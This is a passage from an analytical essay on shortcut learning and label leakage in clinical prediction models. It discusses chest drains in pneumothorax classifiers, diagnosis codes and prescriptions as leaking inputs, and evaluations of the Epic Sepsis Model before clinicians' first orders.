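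Training on both hospitals together doesn't solve this either. In the combined records, 90 of 198 drained patients have a pneumothorax, or 45%. That rate is too low for hospital A and too high for hospital B, and a model that can't tell the hospitals apart can't do better with the drain alone.

A change in how common the disease is would be easier to handle. If hospital A's treatment policy stayed the same while the share of patients with a pneumothorax doubled to 20%, the likelihood ratio would still be 30, and anyone who knew the new share could calculate that a patient with a drain had an 88% chance of having a pneumothorax. Castro and colleagues call this prevalence shift and describe standard corrections for it. They call it manifestation shift when a disease appears differently in the body from one dataset to another, and they warn that correcting for it takes strong assumptions about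 what has changed. A new treatment policy resembles manifestation shift if a drain counts as part of the patient's anatomy. Hospital B could correct for the new policy by counting its own drains, with and without pneumothorax, if it had reliable labels for both.

Because draining treats the pneumothorax, a drain can become weaker evidence overnight, even within one hospital. If half of hospital A's 60 drained pneumothoraces have resolved by the next morning, only 30 of the 78 drained patients still have a pneumothorax. The probability of pneumothorax in a drained patient has then fallen from 77% on the day of treatment to 38%.

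Even so, the drain is better evidence than the cues in the usual examples of spurious correlation. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, imagine a program trained to detect diagnoses in medical notes from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the disease and how they write their notes, so the program learns to rely on formatting, and its accuracy drops at new hospitals. Bell and Wang discuss a real case, a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in three American hospitals by Zech and colleagues. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital.

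Formatting and tokens identify the patient's hospital, and some hospitals have more of the disease than others. Among patients of a single hospital with a single style, they would not help predict who is ill. The drain still predicts disease within each hospital. Drained patients are about 18 times as likely to have a pneumothorax as undrained ones in hospital A, and about three times as likely in hospital B.

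### Anatomy changes too

The appearance of the lung edge also varies between hospitals. Pneumothoraces may be larger at one hospital than at another, and more of its patients may be lying flat. Scanners and imaging protocols differ too, which Castro and colleagues describe as one of the most notorious sources of mismatch in medical imaging.

The drain studies contain some evidence of this. CheXNet did better on wide pneumothoraces than on narrow ones, so a hospital whose patients have narrower pneumothoraces would see worse results from the same model. The models that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on CheXpert did much worse on NIH-CXR14 than on CheXpert even when no image had a drain. A difference in treatment policy can't account for that drop, though the quality of the NIH-CXR14 labels may account for some of it.

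A drain can be a dependable marker. If hospital A trains a model on its own records, uses it on similar patients at the same stage of treatment, and keeps treating them as before, then 77% is the correct figure for a drained patient. Some parts of treatment policy may hardly vary at all. Almost any hospital would probably treat a tension pneumothorax immediately, for example. A stable policy would make the drain dependable whether or not its correlation with the diagnosis is causal.

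So anatomy is more stable than treatment only by degree, and in a given pair of hospitals treatment could even be the more stable of the two. When the lung edge becomes harder to see, the usual reasons are a smaller pneumothorax, a different position or a poorer image, and a radiologist would have the same difficulty with that image. But the meaning of a drain can change between hospitals with no visible sign, since a drained patient in hospital A and one in hospital B might have identical radiographs.

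The other difference is that people choose a treatment policy and can change it quickly, perhaps because of the model itself. Suppose a new model finds many small pneumothoraces that doctors would have missed, and the doctors decide to monitor them without inserting a drain. The share of pneumothorax patients with a drain then falls, and the figures the model learned are out of date.

Instability is a good reason to count the drains again when a model that relies on them is moved to another hospital or kept running for years. But it gives little reason to call the drain spurious in a hospital where the policy is known and steady. Any objection there has to rest on timing or on what the doctor already knows.

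## When does a treatment in the data count as leakage?

Researchers usually call timing problems leakage, but they also use the word more broadly, for three different things. A model may receive information that does not exist yet when its prediction is needed. It may receive information that helped to decide the label, which makes the test circular. Or it may receive information that is available in time and played no part in the label, but that records what a clinician had already concluded about the same disease. A treatment marker can cause any of these problems.

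Definitions of leakage often don't distinguish treatments given before the prediction from those given after it. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, gives as examples a billing code, procedure or medication "that is downstream of the diagnosis". That covers both a drug the patient has taken for years and a drug that a doctor will prescribe tomorrow. Only the first is available to a model making a prediction today, so the two need different remedies.

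### Information from the future

The most obvious error is to train or test a model on information it will not have when it is used. Diagnosis codes are a common source of this error, because hospitals use them for billing and finalize them only after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record shows only abdominal pain. A model that predicts the death from the final list of codes would be using a cardiac arrest that had not yet happened on that day.

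Ramadan and colleagues tested how well models could predict in-hospital death from such codes alone. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. The patient died in 2.0% of the admissions. The team trained three common types of model on the codes, without vital signs, blood results or drugs, and set aside a fifth of the data for testing. The AUROCs were 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record.

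The most influential codes explain the high scores. In the simplest model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. Oddly, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in another model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that a patient is probably stable when clinicians record something so minor.

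Some of these codes would be a problem even with perfect timestamps. The two most important codes in one model were palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status, which both often mean that doctors already think the patient may die. Using each code only from the moment it was recorded would keep out information from the future, but the model's input would still include the doctors' conclusion.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something that happened during a hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review does not show how much the codes improved those 37 models. The experiment also had no comparison model limited to diagnoses that doctors knew on admission, such as a broken limb or long-standing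 diabetes.

The recommended fix is to give the model only what the record system had stored by the prediction time, because other dates can mislead. For example, American hospitals flag some diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff add the flag after they have coded the stay, so it is not a safe filter.

A treatment can also leak information from the future because of where researchers end each record. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe datasets in which the records of patients with a disease stop when the disease begins, while everyone else's run until discharge. Events typical of the last days in hospital, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mainly in the records of patients without the disease. A model can learn to treat coming off a ventilator as a sign that the patient doesn't have the disease,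 largely because of where the records stop. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) points out that the same mistake can occur in testing, when a benchmark gives a model the complete record but grades a decision from an earlier point.

Using information recorded after the prediction time is an error whatever the model is used for, because the model will not have that information when it makes the prediction. Setting a later prediction time removes the problem. For example, a researcher sorting last year's admissions can use the diagnosis codes because they have already been recorded.

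### Labels that depend on the treatment

Many studies define a disease partly by its treatment. *Value of Multiomics Over Clinical Risk Factors in Hypertension Prediction* counted a person as having high blood pressure if national registers showed a diagnosis code or special drug reimbursement for it, or a purchase of certain blood-pressure drugs. This is a sensible way to find patients who never went to hospital for the condition. But there would be leakage if a model trained on such a label also had the same drug purchases among its inputs.

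Suppose the rule labels 100 of 1,000 people as having high blood pressure, 60 of whom bought a listed drug. A model that used only purchases would find those 60 with no false positives, because the rule labels every buyer as positive, and its AUROC would be 0.80. Someone who takes one of the drugs for angina would count as a correct prediction. Record-based definitions of sepsis carry a similar risk when they use orders for antibiotics and cultures to date the suspected infection.

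Leakage can also come from the measurements used to define a disease. Doctors define chronic kidney disease largely by measurements of kidney function, such as creatinine in the blood, and many models for detecting the disease use those same measurements. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies and found that accuracy averaged 95.48% in those with high leakage and 80.2% in those without.

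Leakage probably explains only part of that 15-point difference. When Hossain and colleagues themselves added the defining measurements to four models, accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 points, from levels already above 92%. The studies in the review also used different patients, and several relied on the same small benchmark of 400 people.

Circular inputs can still be useful, because software that only applies the labelling rule may save somebody work. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* accepts that a model given the measurements that define the disease can help classify patients automatically, but not that its high scores are evidence of early prediction. The same distinction applies to the autism screening models in *Label leakage unmasked*, which received the questionnaire answers that had produced their labels. They could reproduce the questionnaire's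 scoring rule without learning anything else about autism. Whatever a model's intended use, a circular test is never evidence that it can recognize a disease independently of the rule.

Radiograph labels can depend on the drain in a less obvious way. No labelling rule for pneumothorax mentions drains, but software that searches reports for the disease's name can label an image positive when the report says "chest drain inserted yesterday for pneumothorax, lung now fully expanded". The report mentions pneumothorax because of the drain, so a model that detects the drain will match the label.

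More careful reading of the reports would fix that mistake but not remove all of the label's dependence on the drain. A radiologist who sees a drain may look harder for a thin rim of air, and report one that would go unmentioned in a patient without a drain. The editing test that Castro and colleagues propose can reveal this dependence if the imagined edit erases the drain. A label from a CT scan would be less likely to change under that edit, because air is much easier to see on CT.

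### A clinician's conclusion among the inputs

The best-known case involving drugs comes from Maine. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) wanted to identify people likely to develop high blood pressure, so that lifestyle changes or early treatment could prevent it. Their model, described in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used one year of a person's health records to estimate the chance of a first diagnosis in the following year. They trained it on 823,627 people and tested it on 680,810 people a year later, excluding anyone with an earlier recorded diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.917 in the training group and 0.870 in the later one. Prescriptions made up 98 of the model's 169 inputs.

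Three years later, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed out a serious problem in a letter to the journal, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*. The study's appendix ranked the inputs by importance, and five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. They argued that the model might be picking out people who already had the condition but whose records lacked the diagnosis, which a doctor could infer from the prescription alone. They asked for the AUROC after the problem was corrected. The journal invited the study's corresponding author to reply, but he did not respond.

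The prescriptions came from the year before the diagnosis, and the label came only from diagnosis codes, so the drug data contained neither future information nor part of the label. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, objects that such data would not be available for a new patient. That is true of someone whom no doctor has treated yet, but the Maine model was meant for people with a year of records, including prescriptions. The main problem is that doctors had probably prescribed many of these drugs for high blood pressure, which means they had in effect already diagnosed it.

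Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues blur this point. When they removed mechanical ventilation from a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. But ventilation usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, so the model was using information from the future, and we can learn little from the drop about the drugs in Maine. They also describe a leaking input as a consequence of the outcome, but by that definition a high blood-pressure reading would be a leak too.

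By a rough calculation, the drugs could explain the model's whole improvement over earlier ones only if nearly half of the people with a "new" diagnosis were already taking one of them. Ye, Fu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models, and theirs reached 0.87. The calculation assumes that their model would have reached 0.80 without the drugs, that 5% of people with no new diagnosis took one, and that the model ranked everyone on a drug above everyone else but otherwise ranked people as well as it would have without the drugs. A great many of the new cases would therefore have to be old ones, which is possible, since 11% of the training group received a first diagnosis within a single year.

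Whether this is an error depends on how the model is used. It is an error if the goal is prevention, because nobody can prevent a disease that a doctor is already treating. But if a clinic wanted to find treated patients whose diagnosis was missing from their records, the same five drugs would be some of the best inputs available. The clinic would still have to check each patient, because some would be taking one of the drugs for a different condition.

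### Why banning future data is not enough

The usual advice on leakage is the "no time machine" rule, under which a model may use only information available at the time of prediction. The Maine model met this requirement. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that the rule is not nuanced enough to avoid leakage in clinical models.

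Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, describe a problem the rule misses. When a doctor suspects that a patient is getting worse and orders a test, a model that runs afterwards can properly use the order. But the order did not exist before the doctor became suspicious, so a good score that depends on such orders is no evidence that the model would have worked at that earlier stage, even though every timestamp is correct.

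Deleting the orders does not fully solve the problem, because worried staff also measure blood pressure more often, ask for other specialists' opinions and write longer notes. Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published results of models with full records. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) observes that notes can mention a decision before anyone formally carries it out, so a filter that removes the order may leave the plan in the note.

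Yang and colleagues would instead evaluate the model on predictions made before the first recorded sign that a doctor suspected the condition, such as an order for a relevant test. They would then repeat the evaluation using other plausible signs as the cutoff. They acknowledge that a doctor may have suspected the condition earlier without recording it.

Davis and colleagues also differ from most writers on the subject in accepting that some label leakage is appropriate. They define label leakage as the contamination of inputs with information about the outcome, and they use real clinical models to illustrate appropriate and inappropriate cases. The blood-pressure drugs fit this view, since they are a poor input for prevention but a good one for completing records. To tell such cases apart, Davis and colleagues recommend considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

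### Three questions about a chest drain

These terms are broad. On a plain reading, cadence is when and how often the model makes a prediction; perspective is the position of the person making or using that prediction, including what they already know; and applicability is which patients the prediction is for.

A model that reads a single radiograph cannot see a drain inserted after the image was taken, but how often the model runs still matters. If it is supposed to run once, when the patient arrives, later images with drains are poor training material, as in the earlier emergency department example, and including them in the test set makes the model look better than it is.

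If the model runs on every image, drains are ordinary inputs, but the score can mislead. A patient might have one image before treatment and five afterwards, all showing a pneumothorax. A model that misses the first and catches the other five has a per-image sensitivity of 83%, but it missed the pneumothorax in the only image taken before the doctors knew about it.

A doctor who has put in a chest drain learns nothing new from an alert based on that drain. But the drain helps a researcher who is searching a hospital archive for past cases of pneumothorax and has not met the patients. The pixels may be identical in both situations, and the model does not break the "no time machine" rule in either.

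A drain can raise the model's AUROC only in a group that includes patients with and without drains. If the model is meant only for patients with drains, or only for patients without them, the drain cannot help it separate those who have air around the lung from those who do not, because it is either in every radiograph or in none. In a mixed group, part of the score measures how well the model separates treated patients from untreated ones, which the hospital could do from its procedure records without a radiograph.

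These questions would not reveal a label that depends on the drain. A developer could choose the right moment, user and patients and still train the model on reports that mention a pneumothorax only because of the drain. The labels need a separate check, ideally by having experts relabel a sample using CT scans taken at about the same time as the original images.

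## What happens when sepsis models are scored before treatment begins?

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection makes organs fail, contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so hospitals want a warning before their doctors notice any signs.

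No single test detects sepsis, so researchers define it by a combination of entries in the record, such as signs of infection together with a failing organ. They usually date its onset to when a patient first meets that definition. Doctors often act earlier. When they suspect sepsis, they order a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a lactate measurement, because lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. They often start antibiotics before the culture result is back. The record system timestamps each order, so the time of the first one can serve as the cut-off that Yang and colleagues recommend.

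In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders cultures at 14:05 and an antibiotic at 14:10, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 15:00. A model that uses antibiotic orders raises its score at 14:15. This counts as a successful prediction, 45 minutes early, if the evaluation includes every score before 15:00, but not if it includes only scores before 14:05, when the doctor ordered cultures.

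### The Michigan results

Kamran and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals have used this model, which comes from Epic Systems, a seller of electronic record software. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The first antibiotic order came a median of 55 minutes before that point, compared with 46 minutes for cultures and 43 for lactate. A quarter of the first antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before it.

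The team calculated the AUROC from the highest score in each hospitalization before a cut-off time. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are for scores of 6 or more, the level at which Michigan's system alerted staff.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

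The first row doesn't measure early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, almost exactly the rate among all patients, so an alert at that stage did little to help staff identify who would develop it.

The model performed worse when scored before diagnostic orders than before treatment orders. Its AUROC was 0.49 before any diagnostic order (cultures or lactate) and 0.55 before any treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). It was 0.53 before the first blood culture order and 0.61 before the first order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model benefited from doctors' decisions to test. They also note that diagnostic orders tended to come before treatment orders, which makes predicting sepsis before them harder for any model.

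An order doesn't always mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. Lactate was the first order in 47.1% of sepsis cases, and doctors also measure it for other reasons. If some of those orders had nothing to do with infection, the strictest cut-off discarded scores that could still have been useful. But doctors order blood cultures specifically to look for infection, and the model also did little better than chance when scored before those orders.

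### How much of the fall comes from the orders?

With an earlier cut-off, the model has less data and the patients are less ill, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not by itself show that the model relied on the doctors' orders. At the first order, sepsis patients' records held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria.

In one of two checks, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders their records held when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse when scored on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The gap was smaller in groups with more orders, so a lack of data probably explains some of the drop.

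They also built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no clinician orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. By crude subtraction, the use of orders could account for the remaining 0.06, or about two-fifths of the fall in Epic's model.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Epic's model could lose more kinds of data when the cut-off moved, including laboratory data, so part of the 0.06 may reflect missing test results. But nursing scores can include a nurse's concern about a patient, so the comparison model may have picked up some clinical suspicion even without orders. The comparison makes it unlikely that orders explain the whole fall, but it doesn't show exactly how much they explain.

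Using each patient's highest score creates a further problem. The AUROC of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48) is worse than guessing, probably because patients without sepsis had more scores, and so more chances of a high one. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours.

A model that produced a new random number each time would show how strong this effect could be. If a sepsis patient had 5 hours of scores and a patient without sepsis had 86, the sepsis patient would have the higher maximum only about 5% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.05. Over the whole stay, the bias would reverse because sepsis patients stayed for a median of 268 hours, and the same model would get 0.76. Real scores change slowly, so the real effect must be far smaller, but it would tend to make 0.87 too high and both of the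 other figures too low.

It may also explain the fall between those two figures, depending on when scoring ended for patients without sepsis, which Kamran and colleagues do not specify in their main text. If scoring ended at discharge for these patients in both tests, the earlier cut-off shortened the record only for sepsis patients and lowered the AUROC. The comparison model would have had the same disadvantage, so this could account for some of its 0.09 drop.

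Because both figures come from the same patients, using a single hospital is less of a problem for measuring the fall than for judging whether other hospitals would see it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Michigan study, found an AUROC of 0.63 before onset. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and arrived at 0.65, but results varied so much between sites that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

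The study gives good evidence that the original model was of little use at Michigan before doctors acted, but weaker evidence about why. The model may have relied on signs of what doctors had already done, or the patients may not have looked ill yet. A developer needs to know which explanation is right, but in either case the model would not give doctors an early warning.

### Predicting death from billing records

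The study of 42.9 million admissions that Yang and colleagues cited is *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). Its data came from 973 American hospitals.

The inputs were demographic details, how and where the patient was admitted, and every charge on the bill for the first calendar day. One heart attack patient's bill lists aspirin, heparin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The bill doesn't include the test results, but a reader could still guess the diagnosis.

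The model's AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. The team compared it with a published model that used the full record, including notes and vital signs, and had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77 on the same outcomes.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". A model can reach an AUROC of 0.89 for hospital deaths using billing records, so a developer who reports that score has not shown that the model measures anything beyond what the staff already suspect.

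Doctors order tests and treatments in response to a patient's condition, so the orders and the vital signs contain much of the same information. Two full-record models can therefore reach the same accuracy even if one relies on the orders and the other on blood pressure and blood results. To find out which data a particular model relies on, researchers have to test it, for instance by removing the orders or by scoring the model before any orders are placed.

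The figures are also less similar than they look. About 11% of the time, the billing model ranked a survivor above a patient who died, compared with 5% for the benchmark. The comparison is indirect because the benchmark came from different patients in two hospitals. The billing model was also at a disadvantage because it had only half an hour of charges for someone admitted at 11:30 p.m.

Clinicians' decisions also don't account for all of the 0.89. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that demographic and admission details alone captured most of the benchmark's performance, and some of these details, such as age, don't reflect clinicians' decisions. Death is also a different target from sepsis. It depends partly on the treatment a patient receives, so treatment may deserve a larger role in predicting it.

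### What happened when hospitals used the alerts

The strongest evidence for the original Epic model is a randomized study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis*, assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care with or without an alert. MetroHealth identifies the algorithm as Epic's, and the trial ran in 2019, before Epic released its revised version. The hospital silenced the alerts in the group without them but recorded their times, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

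Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group (p = 0.039). They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Overall antibiotic use did not differ between the groups.

This is consistent with the Michigan result because the trial measured when patients received antibiotics, while Kamran and colleagues measured whether the score could identify sepsis before a doctor acted. The alert also went to a pharmacist, who could have sped up delivery of a drug that the doctor had already decided to give. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion may still help if it gets the antibiotic to the patient sooner. The trial cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist. It also took place in an emergency department, where most patients have just arrived.

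Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports on another emergency study, which had a less encouraging result. Burgin analyzed 226 patients and said that many alerts came well after the antibiotic orders. Several patients whom a panel of physicians judged to have sepsis set off no alert.

The timing of alerts relative to treatment probably varies a good deal between hospitals. A presentation from the Ohio Hospital Association (2021) describes a silent emergency alert that fired before patients received antibiotics 53.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, the alert could not have led to earlier antibiotics. The 53.6% figure may still overstate how often the alert gave early warning, since a doctor could have ordered the drug before the alert and a nurse given it afterwards.

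The largest study of patient outcomes is a 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, with 101,138 encounters in one health system. After clinicians began to see Epic's scores, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% that a model of earlier care predicted. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. But this was a before-and-after study that compared four months with the scores to more than a year without them. Sepsis became less common in the later period, so the patients may have differed in ways that the predictions didn't account for.

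### The revised model

In 2022, Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when it built the first version. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, a co-author of both Michigan studies, had criticized the old definition as imprecise because it relied on billing codes alone.

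*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) scores predictions before treatment, using the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the cut-off. When the journalist Anuja Vaidya covered a critical review of Epic's tools, a company spokesperson pointed to an independent validation in four health systems, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. This paper fits that description.

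The study covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits that did not lead to admission. The lead time in the table is for patients the model correctly flagged, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Median lead before first order | Median stay without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 0.7 days |
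| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 1.0 day |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 0.2 days |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 in the earlier Michigan study. The revised model also did better than the original on the same patients, both before they met the sepsis criteria and before the first order. This is the best evidence so far that a sepsis model can predict cases before doctors respond to them.

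Michigan's 0.80 can't be compared directly with the old 0.47 to measure the improvement, though, because the two studies included different patients. The old study included only inpatients, and those without sepsis had a median stay of more than three days. In the new study, the median stay without sepsis was under a day at Michigan and about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, so these patients had fewer chances to reach a high score. Many of them probably came in with minor problems and were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, the original model also scored higher in the new study, between 0.65 and 0.84, than its 0.62 in the earlier one.

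A Boston study shows that a sepsis model's measured performance depends heavily on which patients are included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version silently during 198,494 encounters, so its alerts could not influence the doctors. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most of the other patients had gone home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those who went home had sepsis.

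Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test and report no significant loss of performance before treatment. For Sepsis-3, they had already dated onset to the culture or the antibiotics, so excluding scores after either was ordered could hardly change the result. When they excluded scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that drop may reflect a change in the patients, because a measure of precision that rises with the share of sepsis cases also increased, from 0.24 to 0.38.

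Both studies use the Sepsis-3 label, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if the record contains a culture and antibiotics. Because a patient whose sepsis nobody treated cannot count as a case, the studies can show that the model predicts which patients doctors will later treat, but not whether it finds patients doctors would have missed altogether.

The alerts were also live at the four health systems, so an alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient qualify as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates stayed much the same after the new model was introduced. They also left out patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model can't give a dependable warning that early. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of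 the sepsis cases.

False alarms remain common. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

Using each patient's highest score is a problem for the revised model too. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used 31,951 hospitalizations to test a version without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score. They then assessed the model every hour, taking its highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

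Local training may make a large difference here. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within the next 12 hours. But that analysis covered only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. When they tested scores from before the first order, they used each patient's highest score instead. A stricter test would assess individual predictions made before anyone had ordered a culture, lactate or antibiotics, and would compare patients at the same hour of their stay.

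## When is a clinician's earlier judgment a legitimate input?

Evaluating a sepsis model before the first order keeps the doctors' suspicion out of the test. But doctors routinely use one another's suspicions, and some well-known medical scores explicitly include a doctor's judgment or treatment. Those scores are the best argument for using the chest drain as an input, and they also show the limits of that argument.

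### The case for using all the evidence

An estimate of how likely something is should rest on everything one knows that bears on it, a principle philosophers call the requirement of total evidence. Doctors already work this way. *Individual patient data meta-analysis of diagnostic and prognostic studies in obstetrics, gynaecology and reproductive medicine* describes diagnosis as a series of tests, some implicit, that starts with the history and physical examination. According to the paper, studying a test in isolation won't show how useful it is in practice.

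Ignoring a cue can make estimates less accurate. In the invented hospital A, 10% of patients had a pneumothorax, so someone who ignores drains and has no other information can do no better than give every patient a 10% chance. Taking drains into account raises the estimate to 77% for patients with a drain and lowers it to 4.3% for the rest. One common measure of error averages the squared gap between each estimate and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none) over all patients. Using drains lowers this error from 0.090 to 0.052.

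This holds for any cue, because a person who knows about the drain can still give both groups the same estimate. Knowing about it therefore can't make the best available estimate worse on average, and it improves the estimate whenever the disease is more common in one group than in the other.

Ignoring the drain also gives an estimate that is wrong both for patients who have one and for patients who don't, because it averages the two groups. Take the faint line from the earlier example, which is five times as common with a pneumothorax as without one. A hospital A patient with that line has a 36% chance of pneumothorax if the drain is ignored, but the chance is 94% for those who also have a drain and 18% for those who don't.

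The argument holds only on average, so a patient whose pneumothorax has resolved with the drain still in place will get a worse estimate than if the drain had been ignored. It also holds only if the treatment policy stays fixed. Using hospital A's two figures in hospital B gives an error of 0.120, worse than the 0.090 from giving everyone 10%. Hospital B's own figures would reduce the error only to 0.087, so counting the drain there could improve the estimates only slightly and could worsen them by more.

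The argument is also limited because it compares the best possible use of the evidence with and without the drain. A neural network has to learn about the lung edge and the drain at the same time, and it may learn less about the edge if the drain already predicts most of the labels. The classifier that Fel and colleagues trained on perfectly matched drains and labels is an extreme case. The principle therefore supports counting the drain as evidence, but it does not justify trusting a network that learned to use the drain on its own and may have neglected the lung as a result.

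### Reading images with the history

In most cases, radiologists know something about the patient when they read an image. The request form usually gives a reason for the scan, and that reason often includes what another doctor suspects.

In *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, Loy and Irwig (2004) reviewed studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. Of the 16 included articles, 11 compared AUROCs and five compared only sensitivity and specificity. Clinical information improved accuracy overall, and no article found a significant loss of accuracy. In some, sensitivity rose with no fall in specificity, which suggests that readers had not simply become more willing to report disease. The improvement was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible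 but invented information. Loy and Irwig concluded that reading tests with clinical information seems justified, at least for the tests they examined.

The size of the benefit varies widely. In three studies covered by a later review, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, sensitivity rose from 38% to 84%, from 67% to 73% and from 38% to 52%. Specificity also improved in two of the three. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three readers assessed scans of 84 patients, 64 of whom had known active cancer. Accuracy in detecting the primary tumour was 77% without clinical information and 87% with it. Some of that rise may have come from patient histories that mentioned the known cancer.

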